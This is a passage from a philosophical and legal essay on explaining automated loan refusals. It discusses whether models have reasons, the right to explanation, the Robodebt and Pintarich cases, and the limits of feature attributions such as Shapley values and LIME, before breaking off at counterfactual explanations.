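Searle would accept both premises about content if "content" means intrinsic content. If derived content counts, he would have to reject the premise that networks have no content, but any reasons would then belong to the people who supplied the meaning. Borg's view has the same consequence for language models.

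On Dennett's view, a network has content if the intentional stance is useful for predicting its behavior, which excludes the loan formula and very probably includes the language model. Cappelen and Dever's account of SmartCredit attributes content even to a scoring network. This blocks the argument that the network has no reasons because it lacks content, but it doesn't show that the network has reasons, because content is necessary but not sufficient for having a reason. Chalmers also holds that networks can have content, of a kind that needs no mind. Only *Going Whole Hog* also attributes to language models the beliefs, goals and reasoning that motivating reasons require.

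Anyone who uses "reason" to mean a factor, or in Baum and colleagues' functional sense, can instead reject the premise that reasons need contentful states, or most of what that premise requires. The loan formula most plausibly has factors but no motivating reasons, whichever theory of content is right. Whether language models have motivating reasons is an open question, and the experiments make it harder to deny that they have contentful states than to deny that they have reasons. None of these positions denies the premise about law.

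## If the network has no reasons, whose reasons can be asked for?

Even if the sceptics are right that the bank's scoring model has no motivating reasons, the refused applicant may still want to know why people who have recently moved should score lower. A person or an organisation may be able to tell her. Taylor doubts that asking will help her much, and recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes.

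### From reasons to outcomes

Taylor separates the moral case for explanations from the right to them. People have a right only if the case is strong enough to justify the burden on whoever has to explain. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Explanations are valuable because they let people check decisions for fairness, pursue their own goals and spot wider social harm.
2. For some of these purposes a list of factors is enough. For others, people need to know the reason why a factor counts.
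3. An automated system has no reasons to give, and with a complex model even the factors may be out of reach.
4. The organisation that uses the system has reasons, but it usually keeps them secret.
5. So people should pay less attention to why automated systems decide as they do, and more to what the decisions do.

Taylor supports the second step with an example. YouTube may recommend a video because it resembles others the viewer has watched. This is fairly innocent if similarity counts because most people like more of the same, but much less so if it counts because the viewer watches conspiracy theories and people who do so are especially likely to binge.

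The example is convincing, but the third step doesn't follow from it. Taylor says a refused mortgage applicant wants "the justification and motivation" for counting loan history. Whether loan history is a good sign of responsible borrowing depends on how borrowers behave, which a bank can investigate regardless of what goes on inside its software. The motivation, if there was one, belongs to whoever decided to use loan history. The applicant therefore doesn't need the network to provide either the justification or the motivation.

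Taylor anticipates part of this reply and allows that a system may have reasons "by proxy", namely those of the company using it. But companies keep these reasons to themselves. A law can forbid this secrecy, and Taylor accepts that people could reasonably ask for a company's reasons if the company became more open. The remaining worry is burden, since explaining decisions this fully would expose companies to more scrutiny than actuaries or bank managers ever faced. American law already imposes some of that burden, because an employer whose hiring model disadvantages a protected group has to show that the model is job-related.

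Judging outcomes has advantages. Taylor compares it with the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which concerns what women face rather than what misogynists think. A policy can do harm that nobody intended, and its victims shouldn't have to prove a bad motive first. Suppose an audit finds that the bank refuses 40 percent of tenants and 25 percent of homeowners with the same incomes and debts. Nobody could see this gap from a single refusal letter. But to tell whether the gap is unjust, the auditor has to know what the bank counts against tenants and whether it predicts repayment well enough to justify counting it, so the auditor needs the bank's justifying reasons too. The audit also won't show whether a clerk typed this applicant's debt ratio correctly.

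### The interest in knowing the rules

In Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, the authorities arrest Josef K. and eventually execute him without telling him the charge. Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, traces part of the horror to the fact that K. can't influence the rules, adapt his behaviour to them or show that an official has misapplied them. Vredenburgh calls the ability to do these things "informed self-advocacy". On this view, people have a strong interest in it wherever an institution has power over them that they can't realistically avoid. Such institutions can include private ones that control important goods.

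This interest doesn't depend on whether a machine made the decision. Kafka's court had no computers, and an applicant whom a loan officer refuses without explanation is no better off than one whom a formula refuses. A machine also never decides entirely alone, because somebody chose to install it and to act on its output. A right to explanation requires someone who can owe the explanation, and the people who made those choices can.

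Vredenburgh argues that to plan ahead, people need to know what generally leads to a good outcome under the rules. To influence a rule or hold someone to account for it, they need to know the rule and its main justifying reasons. They don't usually need to know the decider's motivating reasons.

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, the government used software to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. The software spread each person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months and then spent six months on benefits appeared to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including when they had no work. Anyone who knows this rule can see what is wrong with it without knowing what the officials were thinking.

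Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that evidence of unfairness is not enough without an explanation. Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013. Every application involved a personality test, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family, and would not know what "red" measured or why it should matter for the job.

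Explanations cost money, and a detailed one may be too hard to follow. Vredenburgh therefore asks only for a high-level description of the rules, with free expert help for those who need it. For a neural network, that description could come from a simpler model that imitates the network's verdicts. This is risky because the simpler model can reach the same verdicts from different inputs, and the bank would then be explaining and defending a rule it doesn't use.

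Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that people have no right to most kinds of explanation in most cases. In an interview, Stanford HAI's *HAI Fellow Kate Vredenburgh* (2020), Vredenburgh concedes that a private employer may owe rejected applicants no more than "some broad strokes". A society has to decide, area by area, how much it wants decision-makers to explain.

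### Explaining a model as if it had beliefs

Zerilli thinks an explanation can use the language of beliefs and aims even if the network has neither in the ordinary sense. When a town council bans tall buildings, residents learn far more from the two or three considerations that influenced the majority than they would from scans of the councillors' brains. According to Zerilli, such an explanation is good enough to assess the decision if it is short enough to understand and lets people predict what the decider would do in other cases.

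Zerilli applies the same standard to networks, following Dennett's intentional stance. Suppose a parole tool "believes" that Hispanic heritage, together with a sibling's conviction for union picketing, indicates high criminality. A prisoner who learns this can challenge the risk score in court without knowing anything about the network's internal numbers.

The bank could likewise write that its model treats people who have recently moved as worse risks. From this the applicant can correctly predict that staying longer at one address would raise the score, and can see what to dispute. The explanation doesn't show whether recent movers really are worse risks. Zerilli accepts that such an explanation allows only someone who already knows the field to assess the decision. A credit analyst might know how recent movers repay their loans, but the applicant would have to get that information from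 the bank.

An explanation can also predict a model's scores while citing a factor the model didn't use. If a model uses criminal history and age, and both correlate with race in the data, an explanation that cites race may predict the scores quite well. Zerilli calls this explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable, since it identifies a real pattern of discrimination. That is a fair point about research, but giving this explanation in a letter to the person concerned would be a mistake, because European and American law both require the explanation to match what the system actually used.

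### The employee who has to answer for the decision

Baum and colleagues want the employee who makes the final decision to receive explanations. They start from a common view that people are directly morally responsible only for what they are in a position to know they are doing. Someone who flips a light switch and, through a freak fault, electrocutes a neighbour is responsible for turning on the light but not for the death. Herbert, the manager whose software leaves a job applicant off its shortlist, is in a similar position if the software is secretly biased. He knows that he is rejecting her, but can't know that he is discriminating against her.

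Suppose a loan officer considers the applicant a good risk, although her score is only 292. Baum and colleagues distinguish disagreements about the facts from disagreements about how they bear on the decision. The officer may know that the applicant has lived at her address for six years, not six months, in which case the formula would give her 300 + 160 − 180 + 144 = 424. Or the officer may accept the six months but think that a move across the street has no bearing on whether she will repay. The officer can check both possibilities if he can see that the address contributed only 12 points. Without that breakdown, he has to defer to the score or overrule it on a hunch.

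They argue that a reviewer who merely agrees with the system adds little, so an explanation matters most when the two disagree. With an explanation, the applicant gains a decider who has reasons. An officer who investigates the refusal and confirms it can tell her what was persuasive.

This doesn't help when no one reviews the decision, and Baum and colleagues accept that going without review may be tolerable when the stakes are very low or time is extremely short. It also helps less with explaining the rule itself. The officer can report that short stays earn few points, but didn't write the formula and may not know why the bank counts them.

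### Why count months at an address at all?

When a bank uses a model to refuse a loan, the refusal depends on choices the bank made. It chose what the model should predict, since "repaying" could mean never missing a payment or eventually paying everything back. It chose the data, which cover only people it had lent to. It also chose the inputs and the cut-off for approval. If it bought the model from a supplier, it chose to rely on the supplier's choices. The applicant can ask the bank to justify each of these choices without supposing that the model has reasons of its own.

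If she had lived at her address for 20 months instead of 6, her score would have been exactly 320 and the bank would have lent to her. So the bank ought to be able to say why another 14 months there would make her an acceptable borrower.

A respectable answer would cite evidence. The bank might have found that 9 in 100 recent movers failed to repay, compared with 6 in 100 other borrowers with similar incomes and debts (these figures are invented). That would be a justifying reason for counting time at an address, and the applicant could contest it. She could point out that 91 in 100 recent movers did repay. She could ask whether the difference comes mostly from people who moved because they had lost a job, and whether the model would predict much worse without this input. She might also accept the figures and argue that it is unfair to penalise tenants who had to move because their landlord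 sold the property.

The bank has to defend the cut-off differently, because no statistical pattern can determine how much risk a bank should take. With a cut-off of 290, it would have accepted her. To justify 320, it could show how many more bad loans it would make at 290 and why it can't absorb the losses.

In the Stanford HAI interview, Vredenburgh also asks whether an algorithm's purpose was good. She suggests that people will build more defensible systems if they expect to have to justify them precisely.

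The bank's original motive for using months at address may have been trivial. Perhaps the supplier's software included the field and nobody thought to remove it. The motive would matter in a lawsuit about intentional discrimination, but it doesn't settle whether the rule is a good one. The bank may defend the rule with evidence it gathered later, as long as it defends the rule it applied.

### When the rule is sound and the result is not

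Even an excellent defence of the rule may leave the applicant dissatisfied, because she asked about her own case and the bank has justified only a general policy. She moved across the street, and nothing about that move suggests that she won't repay.

Many rules that people write and apply have the same feature. A country can justify a minimum driving age without showing that everyone below it would drive badly. The rule, its purpose and a careful 16-year-old's date of birth fully explain why they can't have a licence, although none of this shows that they are unfit to drive. Similarly, the bank can tell the applicant that it counts short stays because of the repayment figures, and that investigating every move would cost too much, without pretending that she is unreliable. She can reply that a phone call is cheap, or ask for an exception if the bank makes them.

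The objection is more serious when the model found the pattern itself. A network with hundreds of inputs may lower someone's score because of a combination that no employee ever considered. The bank then had no reason for counting that combination, although it had reasons for training a network on the data. Zerilli describes a system that found that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover, probably because hospitals treat such patients more aggressively. The pattern was real, but a hospital that relied on it to send asthmatic patients home would endanger them. In other cases nobody can explain the pattern, and even a detailed account of the system may not show whether relying on the pattern is justified.

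In reply, the applicant can ask the bank to justify acting on patterns it hasn't examined. The bank might answer that the network has predicted well in the past. That could be enough to choose which customers get an advertisement, but the pneumonia case shows why it isn't always enough. The bank could look for the patterns that matter most, test whether they hold for the sort of people it used to refuse, and remove inputs it can't defend.

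This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. If the effect of each input depends on all the others, the bank may be unable to state the rule it applied to this applicant. It can then justify using the network in general but not refusing her, and she can contest only its use of the network. A legislature that wants her to be able to contest the refusal would have to make banks use models whose rules they can state, which may be less accurate. The CFPB's withdrawn guidance on complex models was a partial step toward such a requirement.

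### Why officials give reasons

Public officials have long had to explain how general rules apply to particular people. Vredenburgh cites lawyers in the UK who say the purpose of this duty is to show others how a public body is likely to decide in future, and to show the person affected whether there are grounds for an appeal. In EU law, according to *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, the duty exists so that people can challenge decisions and courts can review them. The article finds the duty a useful starting point when EU bodies rely on AI, but concludes that it leaves several matters unclear and that neither data protection law nor the draft AI Act filled the gaps.

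*Lost in Translation* (Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren, 2023) adds that giving reasons can improve the decision, show respect for the person's autonomy and strengthen the institution's authority. An agency can serve most of these purposes by stating and defending its rule and the facts it applied the rule to. But to improve the decision, someone has to think about the reasons before the agency issues it.

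Before an American agency makes a new rule, it often has to publish its proposal, explain why the rule is needed and invite comments. Vredenburgh uses this procedure to show that people can't comment usefully on a rule unless they know the reasons for it. An agency could follow the same procedure for a scoring model. It could announce that it plans to count time at an address, publish its evidence for doing so and let tenants' groups respond before the model scores anyone.

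### The letter that nobody checked

In an Australian tax case, the court looked for the decision in an official's mind. Joseph Pintarich owed about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest. In November 2014 his accountant asked the tax office to waive the interest. An officer, Celantano, discussed the debt with both men and then keyed some details into a template letter. The computer generated the letter, and it went out without Celantano reading it.

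In the letter, the tax office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and stated that this figure included the interest. Pintarich used the letter to get a bank loan and paid in full on the last day. In 2016 the tax office waived only a very small part of the interest. He went to court, arguing that the tax office had already waived the rest in the letter.

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges agreed with Pintarich that the letter offered to settle the whole debt for the lump sum. He still lost, by two votes to one. As AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains, the majority held that a decision requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter appeared to express a conclusion that nobody had reached. Celantano hadn't decided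 whether to waive the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority.

Justice Kerr dissented, reasoning that a court order is a decision even if it contains a slip and doesn't express what the judge intended. If Celantano had dictated a letter and signed it without noticing the typist's mistake, the tax office would have been bound by it. Kerr thought officials could otherwise disown anything they hadn't meant. In Kerr's view, a court should ask whether the official was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would take the result for a decision. Kerr added that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static", because computers increasingly decide without any human mental input, and doubted the majority's view that such a situation was unlikely to arise very often.

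The case involved a simple template, not a machine-learning model, and a human officer who had thought about the debt but not reached a conclusion on the interest. But the majority's test, taken literally, would mean that a fully automated refusal is not a decision unless a statute makes it one. Under Australia's main statute on judicial review, the right to written reasons depends on a decision having been made. A citizen could therefore lose that right because no one had done any reasoning, which would benefit the agency that installed the software.

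Kerr's approach fits much better with asking the institution for its reasons. The tax office designed the template, let staff send letters unread and put the Deputy Commissioner's name at the bottom. It could explain and defend those choices regardless of what Celantano was thinking. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice took a similarly outward view of what a decision is.

Later in 2018, the High Court refused Pintarich permission to appeal, so the majority's ruling stood. Parliament can avoid the problem by passing specific laws. Justice Kerr mentions one on business names, under which a computer program's decision counts as the agency's. In 2023, the royal commission on Robodebt recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services, with a clear way for people to seek review.

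### Explanations that lend authority

If the tax office had attached a computer-generated list of factors to its letter, Pintarich might have trusted the letter even more, although nobody would have considered his request. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues think that explainable AI in general carries this danger. They doubt that a machine's explanation shows respect for anyone or counts as an explanation in the legal sense, which would limit its use in an appeal. But it can still build trust, and so strengthen the authority of a system that may not deserve it.

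They are too pessimistic about appeals, since a person can sometimes win by pointing to one wrong figure on a list of factors. Their warning is strongest where an organisation sends out explanations automatically and no employee takes responsibility for them. To avoid this, someone with the power to change the result would have to read the explanation before it goes out. Celantano could have changed the result, but he never read the letter.

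## What do feature attributions disclose?

Software that compiles the list of factors for a refusal letter usually works from a *feature attribution*, which divides a model's output among its inputs. Like the CFPB's two methods for scorecards, the attribution measures each input against a baseline.

Suppose the average applicant under the loan formula earns 40 thousand, has a debt ratio of 30 percent and has lived at the same address for 30 months. That person scores 300 + 200 − 120 + 60 = 440, which is 148 points more than the refused applicant's 292. The refused applicant earns 8 thousand less, which lowers her score by 40 points at 5 points per thousand. Her debt ratio is 15 percentage points higher, which takes off 60 points, and she has spent 24 fewer months at her address, which takes off 48. Together, these three differences account for the whole 148-point gap.

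The bank could instead compare her with applicants who barely passed. Suppose they average an income of 33 thousand, a debt ratio of 44 percent and 21 months at their address, which gives a score of 331.

| | Refused applicant | Average applicant | Points lost | Just passed | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 32 | 40 | 40 | 33 | 5 |
| Debt ratio (percent) | 45 | 30 | 60 | 44 | 4 |
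| Months at address | 6 | 30 | 48 | 21 | 30 |
| Score | 292 | 440 | 148 | 331 | 39 |

The principal reason for the refusal is the applicant's debt ratio if the bank compares her with the average applicant, but her time at her address if it compares her with people who just passed. Debt ranks last in the second comparison, although the model and her file are the same. Both comparisons are lawful, and she couldn't tell from a letter naming the principal reason which one the bank had made.

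A small attribution doesn't show that an input matters little. Debt lowers her score by only 4 points in the second comparison because people who barely pass are also heavily in debt. Yet she would have got the loan with a debt ratio of 38 percent.

### How much depends on the baseline

In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) tested how often the choice of baseline changes the main reason given for a refusal. They trained a scoring model on simulated credit files, so they knew each applicant's true risk. In each of five runs, they explained 400 refusals by comparing each refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed, first chosen at random and then chosen because their files most resembled the applicant's.

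Switching the comparison group changed the main reason for 32 percent of the refused applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula, while keeping the comparison group fixed, changed the main reason for only about 7 percent. The choice of comparison group mattered more than the model's errors, even though both groups consisted of people who had narrowly passed.

One simulated applicant had recently fallen seriously behind on a payment and was using 53 percent of her credit limit. When she was compared with the randomly drawn group, which also used 53 percent on average, her card debt counted for almost nothing and the late payment more than explained the gap. Her card debt became the main reason when she was compared with the similar group, because everyone in it had also been late with payments but they used only 27 percent of their limits. Sudjianto and Burakov chose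 this case because the change was unusually large.

In the first comparison, the second-largest item against the same applicant was the age of her credit history, although her oldest account was more than 24 years old. The simulated risk rule assigns less risk to newer files when card use is high, and the comparison group had much newer files. A letter citing "length of credit history" would have been accurate, but she would reasonably have taken it for a mistake.

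Lenders can choose from many baselines. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, by Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo (2022), mentions a near-ideal applicant, an applicant with median figures, and the nearest point at which the model would approve the loan. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, by Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), argues for a baseline close to the cut-off. A refusal notice has to explain why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving them, and should show where they fell short.

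Comparing an applicant with people who only just qualified seems right for a letter to one person, since she never had to match an ideal applicant. But the bank should also tell her which comparison it made. She can understand and check "Compared with people who only just qualified, you lost 30 points for your time at your address", whereas "Length of residence" leaves out the comparison that made it the main reason.

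### Sharing out a joint effect

The arithmetic above works because the formula adds up a separate amount for each input. Suppose the bank adds a rule that deducts 30 points if the debt ratio is over 40 percent and the applicant has lived at the address for under 12 months. The refused applicant meets both conditions, so her score falls to 262. The deduction requires both conditions, so it isn't obvious how to divide the 30 points between them.

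The usual answer is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains from a joint venture among the people who took part. Nair and colleagues apply it to refused loans. The share of input i is:

share of i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, including the empty set. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the number of points lost when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others have the baseline's.

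The calculation starts with the baseline person and switches the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, recording how many points the score drops with each switch. The drop from a switch can depend on which inputs have already changed, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order. The fraction in the formula is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

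The three inputs can be switched from the average applicant's values in six different orders. Switching the debt ratio lowers the score by 60 points if it comes before the address, because the 30-point deduction doesn't yet apply, and by 90 if it comes after. Each happens in three of the six orders, so debt's share is the average, 75. By the same reasoning, the address's share is 63 and income's is still 40, which adds up to the new gap of 178. The method has split the deduction equally, adding 15 points each to the shares for debt and address.

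But the applicant would get all 30 points back if either condition no longer applied. If the bank had recorded her months at the address wrongly, correcting the entry would cancel the whole deduction. If the rule used "or" instead of "and", either condition would be enough for the deduction. The Shapley value would still give 15 points to each, but fixing only one would recover nothing. Because the attributions are identical under both rules, she can't tell from them whether fixing one problem would reduce the deduction.

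Shanklin and colleagues show that this splitting can keep the most useful item out of a notice. In their example, a short credit history and heavy card use together add 4 units of risk, but neither adds any alone. Late payments add 3 units and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Splitting the 4 units gives each factor in the pair 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the late payments and the inquiries. If the lender had the wrong figure for card use, correcting it would have removed 4 units, but the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

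There is still a good argument for splitting the deduction. If the method gave each condition the full 30 points, it would count the same deduction twice, and the shares would no longer add up to the gap. Shanklin and colleagues also point out that ranking inputs by what each would recover if changed alone fails under an "or" rule, because neither input would get any credit for the deduction. They conclude that the choice must be justified on grounds other than mathematics.

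The baseline affects the split too. The people who just passed have an average debt ratio of 44 percent, so they already meet the debt condition. With them as the baseline, the address accounts for all 30 points and debt for none.

An exact calculation also takes more computation as the number of inputs grows. For one baseline, it requires the model's output for every combination of the applicant's and the baseline's values, which means 8 combinations for three inputs and more than a million for twenty. The popular software package SHAP approximates Shapley values, usually averaging over many baseline cases instead of using one.

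LIME builds a simple linear model by running the bank's model on many altered copies of the applicant's file and giving the closest copies the most weight. For the original loan formula, LIME would recover the 5, −4 and 2. These numbers describe how her score responds to changes in her file, not how she compares with a baseline.

Under the new rule, LIME's result depends on how much the copies differ from her file. If they all have debt ratios between 43 and 47 percent and stays of 4 to 8 months, every copy gets the deduction, so no slope reflects it. Because the fit is only local, Nair and colleagues consider such methods unsuitable for explaining refusals when the accepted case used for comparison is very different from the refused one.

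### What an attribution leaves open

People who receive a list of factors want to know what would happen if one of them changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of attribution methods can't reliably show this for flexible models. The family includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method often used with neural networks. These methods are *complete*, meaning that the shares add up to the whole gap from the baseline. They are also *linear*, which roughly means that if a model adds up a separate amount for each input, an input's share depends only on its own amount.

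Two networks could both score the applicant 48 points lower for 6 months at an address than for 30. In the first, the score rises steadily, while in the second it falls until the ninth month and then climbs steeply. If time at the address doesn't interact with the other inputs, its attribution is 48 points in both. But staying three more months would raise her score in the first network and lower it in the second.

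Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs always exist if the model is flexible enough, as neural networks of reasonable size are, and the baseline includes cases outside the range of changes in question. Suppose someone has a rule for judging from the attribution alone whether a longer stay would help. If the rule correctly identifies every network in which it would help, it must also misclassify some network in which it would hurt. Guessing has the same trade-off between the two kinds of error.

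The theorem covers the worst case, and attributions may be much more reliable for a bank's actual network, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average performance. For one very simple family of curves, they proved that the attribution's sign gives the wrong direction of change between 25 and 50 percent of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of several standard datasets, changed one input at a time by up to a tenth of its range, and checked whether the attributions predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing. LIME and some other local methods did better on simple tables of data, but no method did well on images.

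These results don't make the attributions false. In both imaginary networks, the applicant does score 48 points less than she would with the baseline's 30 months, but it is a mistake to read this as advice. A lender that wants to know what three more months would do can run the model again with 9 months instead of 6, which is essentially what Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

Lenders can also rule out the second network in advance. Nair and colleagues discuss requiring a model to be *monotonic*, so that, for example, a longer stay can never lower the score. The applicant then knows which direction of change won't lower her score, but she learns this from the constraint, not from the attribution.

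### When methods disagree

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 21 of them had often found that the explanations disagreed. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

Krishna and colleagues compared six feature attribution methods on four datasets. Their explanations differed more on German credit records with 20 inputs than on criminal justice records with seven, and at least as much on neural networks as on simple regression models. In a separate study, they showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of the responses, the practitioners used an arbitrary rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method,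 or didn't know how to choose.

Later work on credit data has found the same problem. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that LIME and SHAP shared only six of their ten most important inputs on the German records. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), the two methods shared eight of ten, but LIME's top input, whether the applicant owned their home, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

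Even one method can give different results for what is practically the same decision. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of replacing exact ages in the input with broad age bands without changing the classifier. The predicted class changed in at most 6 percent of cases in any test. Depending on the test, 45 to 94 percent of cases kept the same class but showed a large change in their SHAP attributions. When the researchers repeated the same calculation, LIME's results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's.

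Overlapping inputs can also change how reasons are ranked. Suppose the bank records debt in two columns that always hold the same figure, and deducts 2 points per percent for each instead of 4 for one. Nobody's score changes. But in a comparison with the average applicant, debt now appears as two items of 30 points each instead of one of 60, so it drops from the principal reason to the last, behind the address at 48 and income at 40.

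Real inputs overlap less neatly, and one model may rely mostly on the first input while an equally accurate model relies mostly on the second. If the bank replaces one model with the other, a ranking that is faithful to each has to reverse. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when inputs overlap in this way. The bank can report "debt" as a single item instead, but then an applicant with an error in one column won't learn which column to check.

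Methods sometimes give different results because they measure different things. Shanklin and colleagues make the same point about tests of faithfulness. One test checks whether the inputs named in an explanation are enough to keep the result the same. Another checks whether the result would change without them. If an explanation of the deduction names only the debt ratio, it passes only the first test under the "or" version of the bank's rule and only the second under the "and" version.

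On their view, calling an explanation "faithful" is incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation claims, and its purpose should settle that. This is more convincing than the idea that one method must be correct and the rest mistaken. But it doesn't excuse LIME's variation between repeated runs on the same file, since each run addresses the same question.

Lenders therefore have a good deal of discretion, and their choice of attribution method can hide a factor that another, equally respectable method would have revealed.

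### Testing the tools on refused borrowers

Disagreement alone doesn't show which tools are good. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), Blattner, Stark and colleagues worked with the nonprofit research centre FinRegLab to test tools meant for American credit-refusal notices. They trained several credit models on real credit bureau data, from a simple regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs. For 3,000 applicants whom a model would have refused, they used each tool to identify the four main drivers of the refusal. Five of the tools came from companies and four were open source.

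In one test, the researchers looked for other applicants whose figures closely matched the refused applicant's on the four named inputs. If those inputs drove the refusal, the model should refuse these similar applicants too. The best group of tools used SHAP to rank inputs by how much they raised the applicant's predicted risk. When these tools chose the inputs, the complex models would have approved only 4 percent of the similar applicants, compared with 28 percent for LIME tools. The LIME result was hardly better than the 33 percent for four inputs picked at random. On the simple regression, the gap was narrower, at 9 percent for the SHAP tools and 18 percent for the LIME tools.

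Two other tools also used SHAP but ranked inputs by the size of their effect, regardless of direction, and they performed worse on the complex models. Ignoring direction could explain this. If an applicant with an excellent income is refused because of heavy debts, her income may well have the largest effect in the calculation, but it worked in her favour and can't be a reason for refusing her.

The tools that did well also agreed with each other more. On the complex models, two of the best tools shared an average of 1.8 of their four drivers, while two LIME tools shared only 0.3. When the researchers grouped similar inputs, such as different measures of late payment, the average for the best tools rose to about 2.3.

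This is the best evidence in favour of attributions. It need not conflict with the theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues, because an input can help to pick out the people a model refuses even if its attribution is a poor guide to the effect of a small change. In a second test, Blattner and colleagues altered the four named inputs. This did more than altering random ones, but even with the best tools it moved only about 13 percent of the refused applicants over the approval threshold, because four inputs rarely decide the outcome alone in a model with hundreds.

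The study has limits that matter for the law. Nobody knew the true drivers of each refusal, so the researchers could only compare the tools with each other and with chance. The data provider had also masked the descriptions of some inputs, so the researchers couldn't test how a lender translates a driver into the words an applicant reads. A lender with a good tool can still send a bad notice if it turns a precise input into a vague phrase.

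### Models that are interpretable by design

A bank can avoid much of this trouble by using a model that needs no post hoc method. Nair and colleagues show that attributions are easy to read off any *additive* model, one that adds up a separate amount for each input. An amount doesn't have to change at a constant rate as its input changes. For example, a bank could give few points for the first year at an address, many for the second and hardly any after that. The attribution for time at the address is the applicant's points for it minus the baseline's, so the bank has no approximation to validate.

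A model with a few joint rules can also remain readable. Instead of splitting the 30-point deduction into 15 and 15, the bank could write, "We deduct 30 points when a debt ratio above 40 percent is combined with less than 12 months at an address." The applicant would know that fixing either problem would remove the whole deduction, which she couldn't learn from the Shapley values.

According to Górski, financial institutions already tend to favour simple scoring algorithms that their own staff can handle. The usual argument against these algorithms is that they are less accurate. Krishna and colleagues note that complex models often predict better, which is why post hoc methods attract so much interest. A bank that predicts less well will refuse more people who would have repaid, and those people also have grounds for complaint. Blattner and colleagues did not evaluate models that are interpretable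 by design, so their results can't show how much a lender would lose by using one.

Readable models don't remove the need for a baseline. The original loan formula is about as readable as a model can be, and it still produced two different principal reasons for the applicant, depending on the baseline. But the bank could publish a readable model in full, and she could then make whichever comparison she liked.

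### Factors, relative to a baseline

An attribution is a statement about a factor's effect relative to a baseline. Anyone with the model can check whether "Your debt ratio lowered your score by 60 points compared with the average applicant" is true, but the sentence doesn't describe anything the model considered. The bank's software calculated the score of 292 without using the average applicant's figures. Another program computed the Shapley values by scoring people who don't exist, such as one with the applicant's debts and the average applicant's address.

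One could compute attributions for a human loan officer too, by giving him hundreds of altered loan applications to judge. The results might show that applicants' postcodes affected his decisions even though he had never thought about postcodes. They would then be factors in his decisions but not his motivating reasons. If the bank used a language model that had motivating reasons, an attribution would be just as poor a substitute for them.

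Attributions don't supply justifying reasons either, even when entirely faithful. Sudjianto and Burakov distinguish an item's share of the score gap from the evidence it adds, beyond the rest of the file, that the applicant will default. In their simulation, refused applicants' use of credit had an average share of 0.42 units but added only 0.19 units of evidence, partly because late payments and inquiries can reveal the same financial stress. Even that evidence would be only part of a justification, since the applicant could still object that counting the item is unfair.

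Suppose a programmer had typed 20 instead of 2 as the number of points per month at an address. A faithful attribution would correctly report that the applicant's short stay lowered her score by 480 points compared with the average applicant. But the bank would have no good reason for deducting the 432 extra points that came from the typo.

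## What do counterfactual explanations disclose?

A counterfactual explanation tells a rejected loan applicant what would have got her the loan. She can't learn this from being told that her debt ratio lowered her score by 60 points compared with the average applicant. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed that anyone who receives an automated decision should be able to get a counterfactual explanation, even if the decision was favourable or a person helped make it. Wachter and Mittelstadt still held that the GDPR gives no right to an explanation of a specific decision, so they were asking organisations to do more than the law required.

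In their example, a bank refuses someone who earns £30,000 and tells them that £45,000 would have been enough. The applicant in the loan example is 28 points short, and any one of these changes would have closed the gap:

- a debt ratio of 38 percent instead of 45 (7 × 4 = 28)
- an income of 37.6 thousand instead of 32 (5.6 × 5 = 28)
- 20 months at her address instead of 6 (14 × 2 = 28)

She can understand each of these without seeing the formula. If the bank used a network with millions of internal numbers, the sentence it sent her would be just as short, and the bank could keep the network secret.

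### Finding the nearest approval

Philosophers often analyse claims about what would have happened by asking what is true in the closest possible world, the one that differs least from ours. Wachter and colleagues turn this idea into a search. The software looks for an altered file, x′, that gets the score the applicant needs while differing as little as possible from her real file, x:

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

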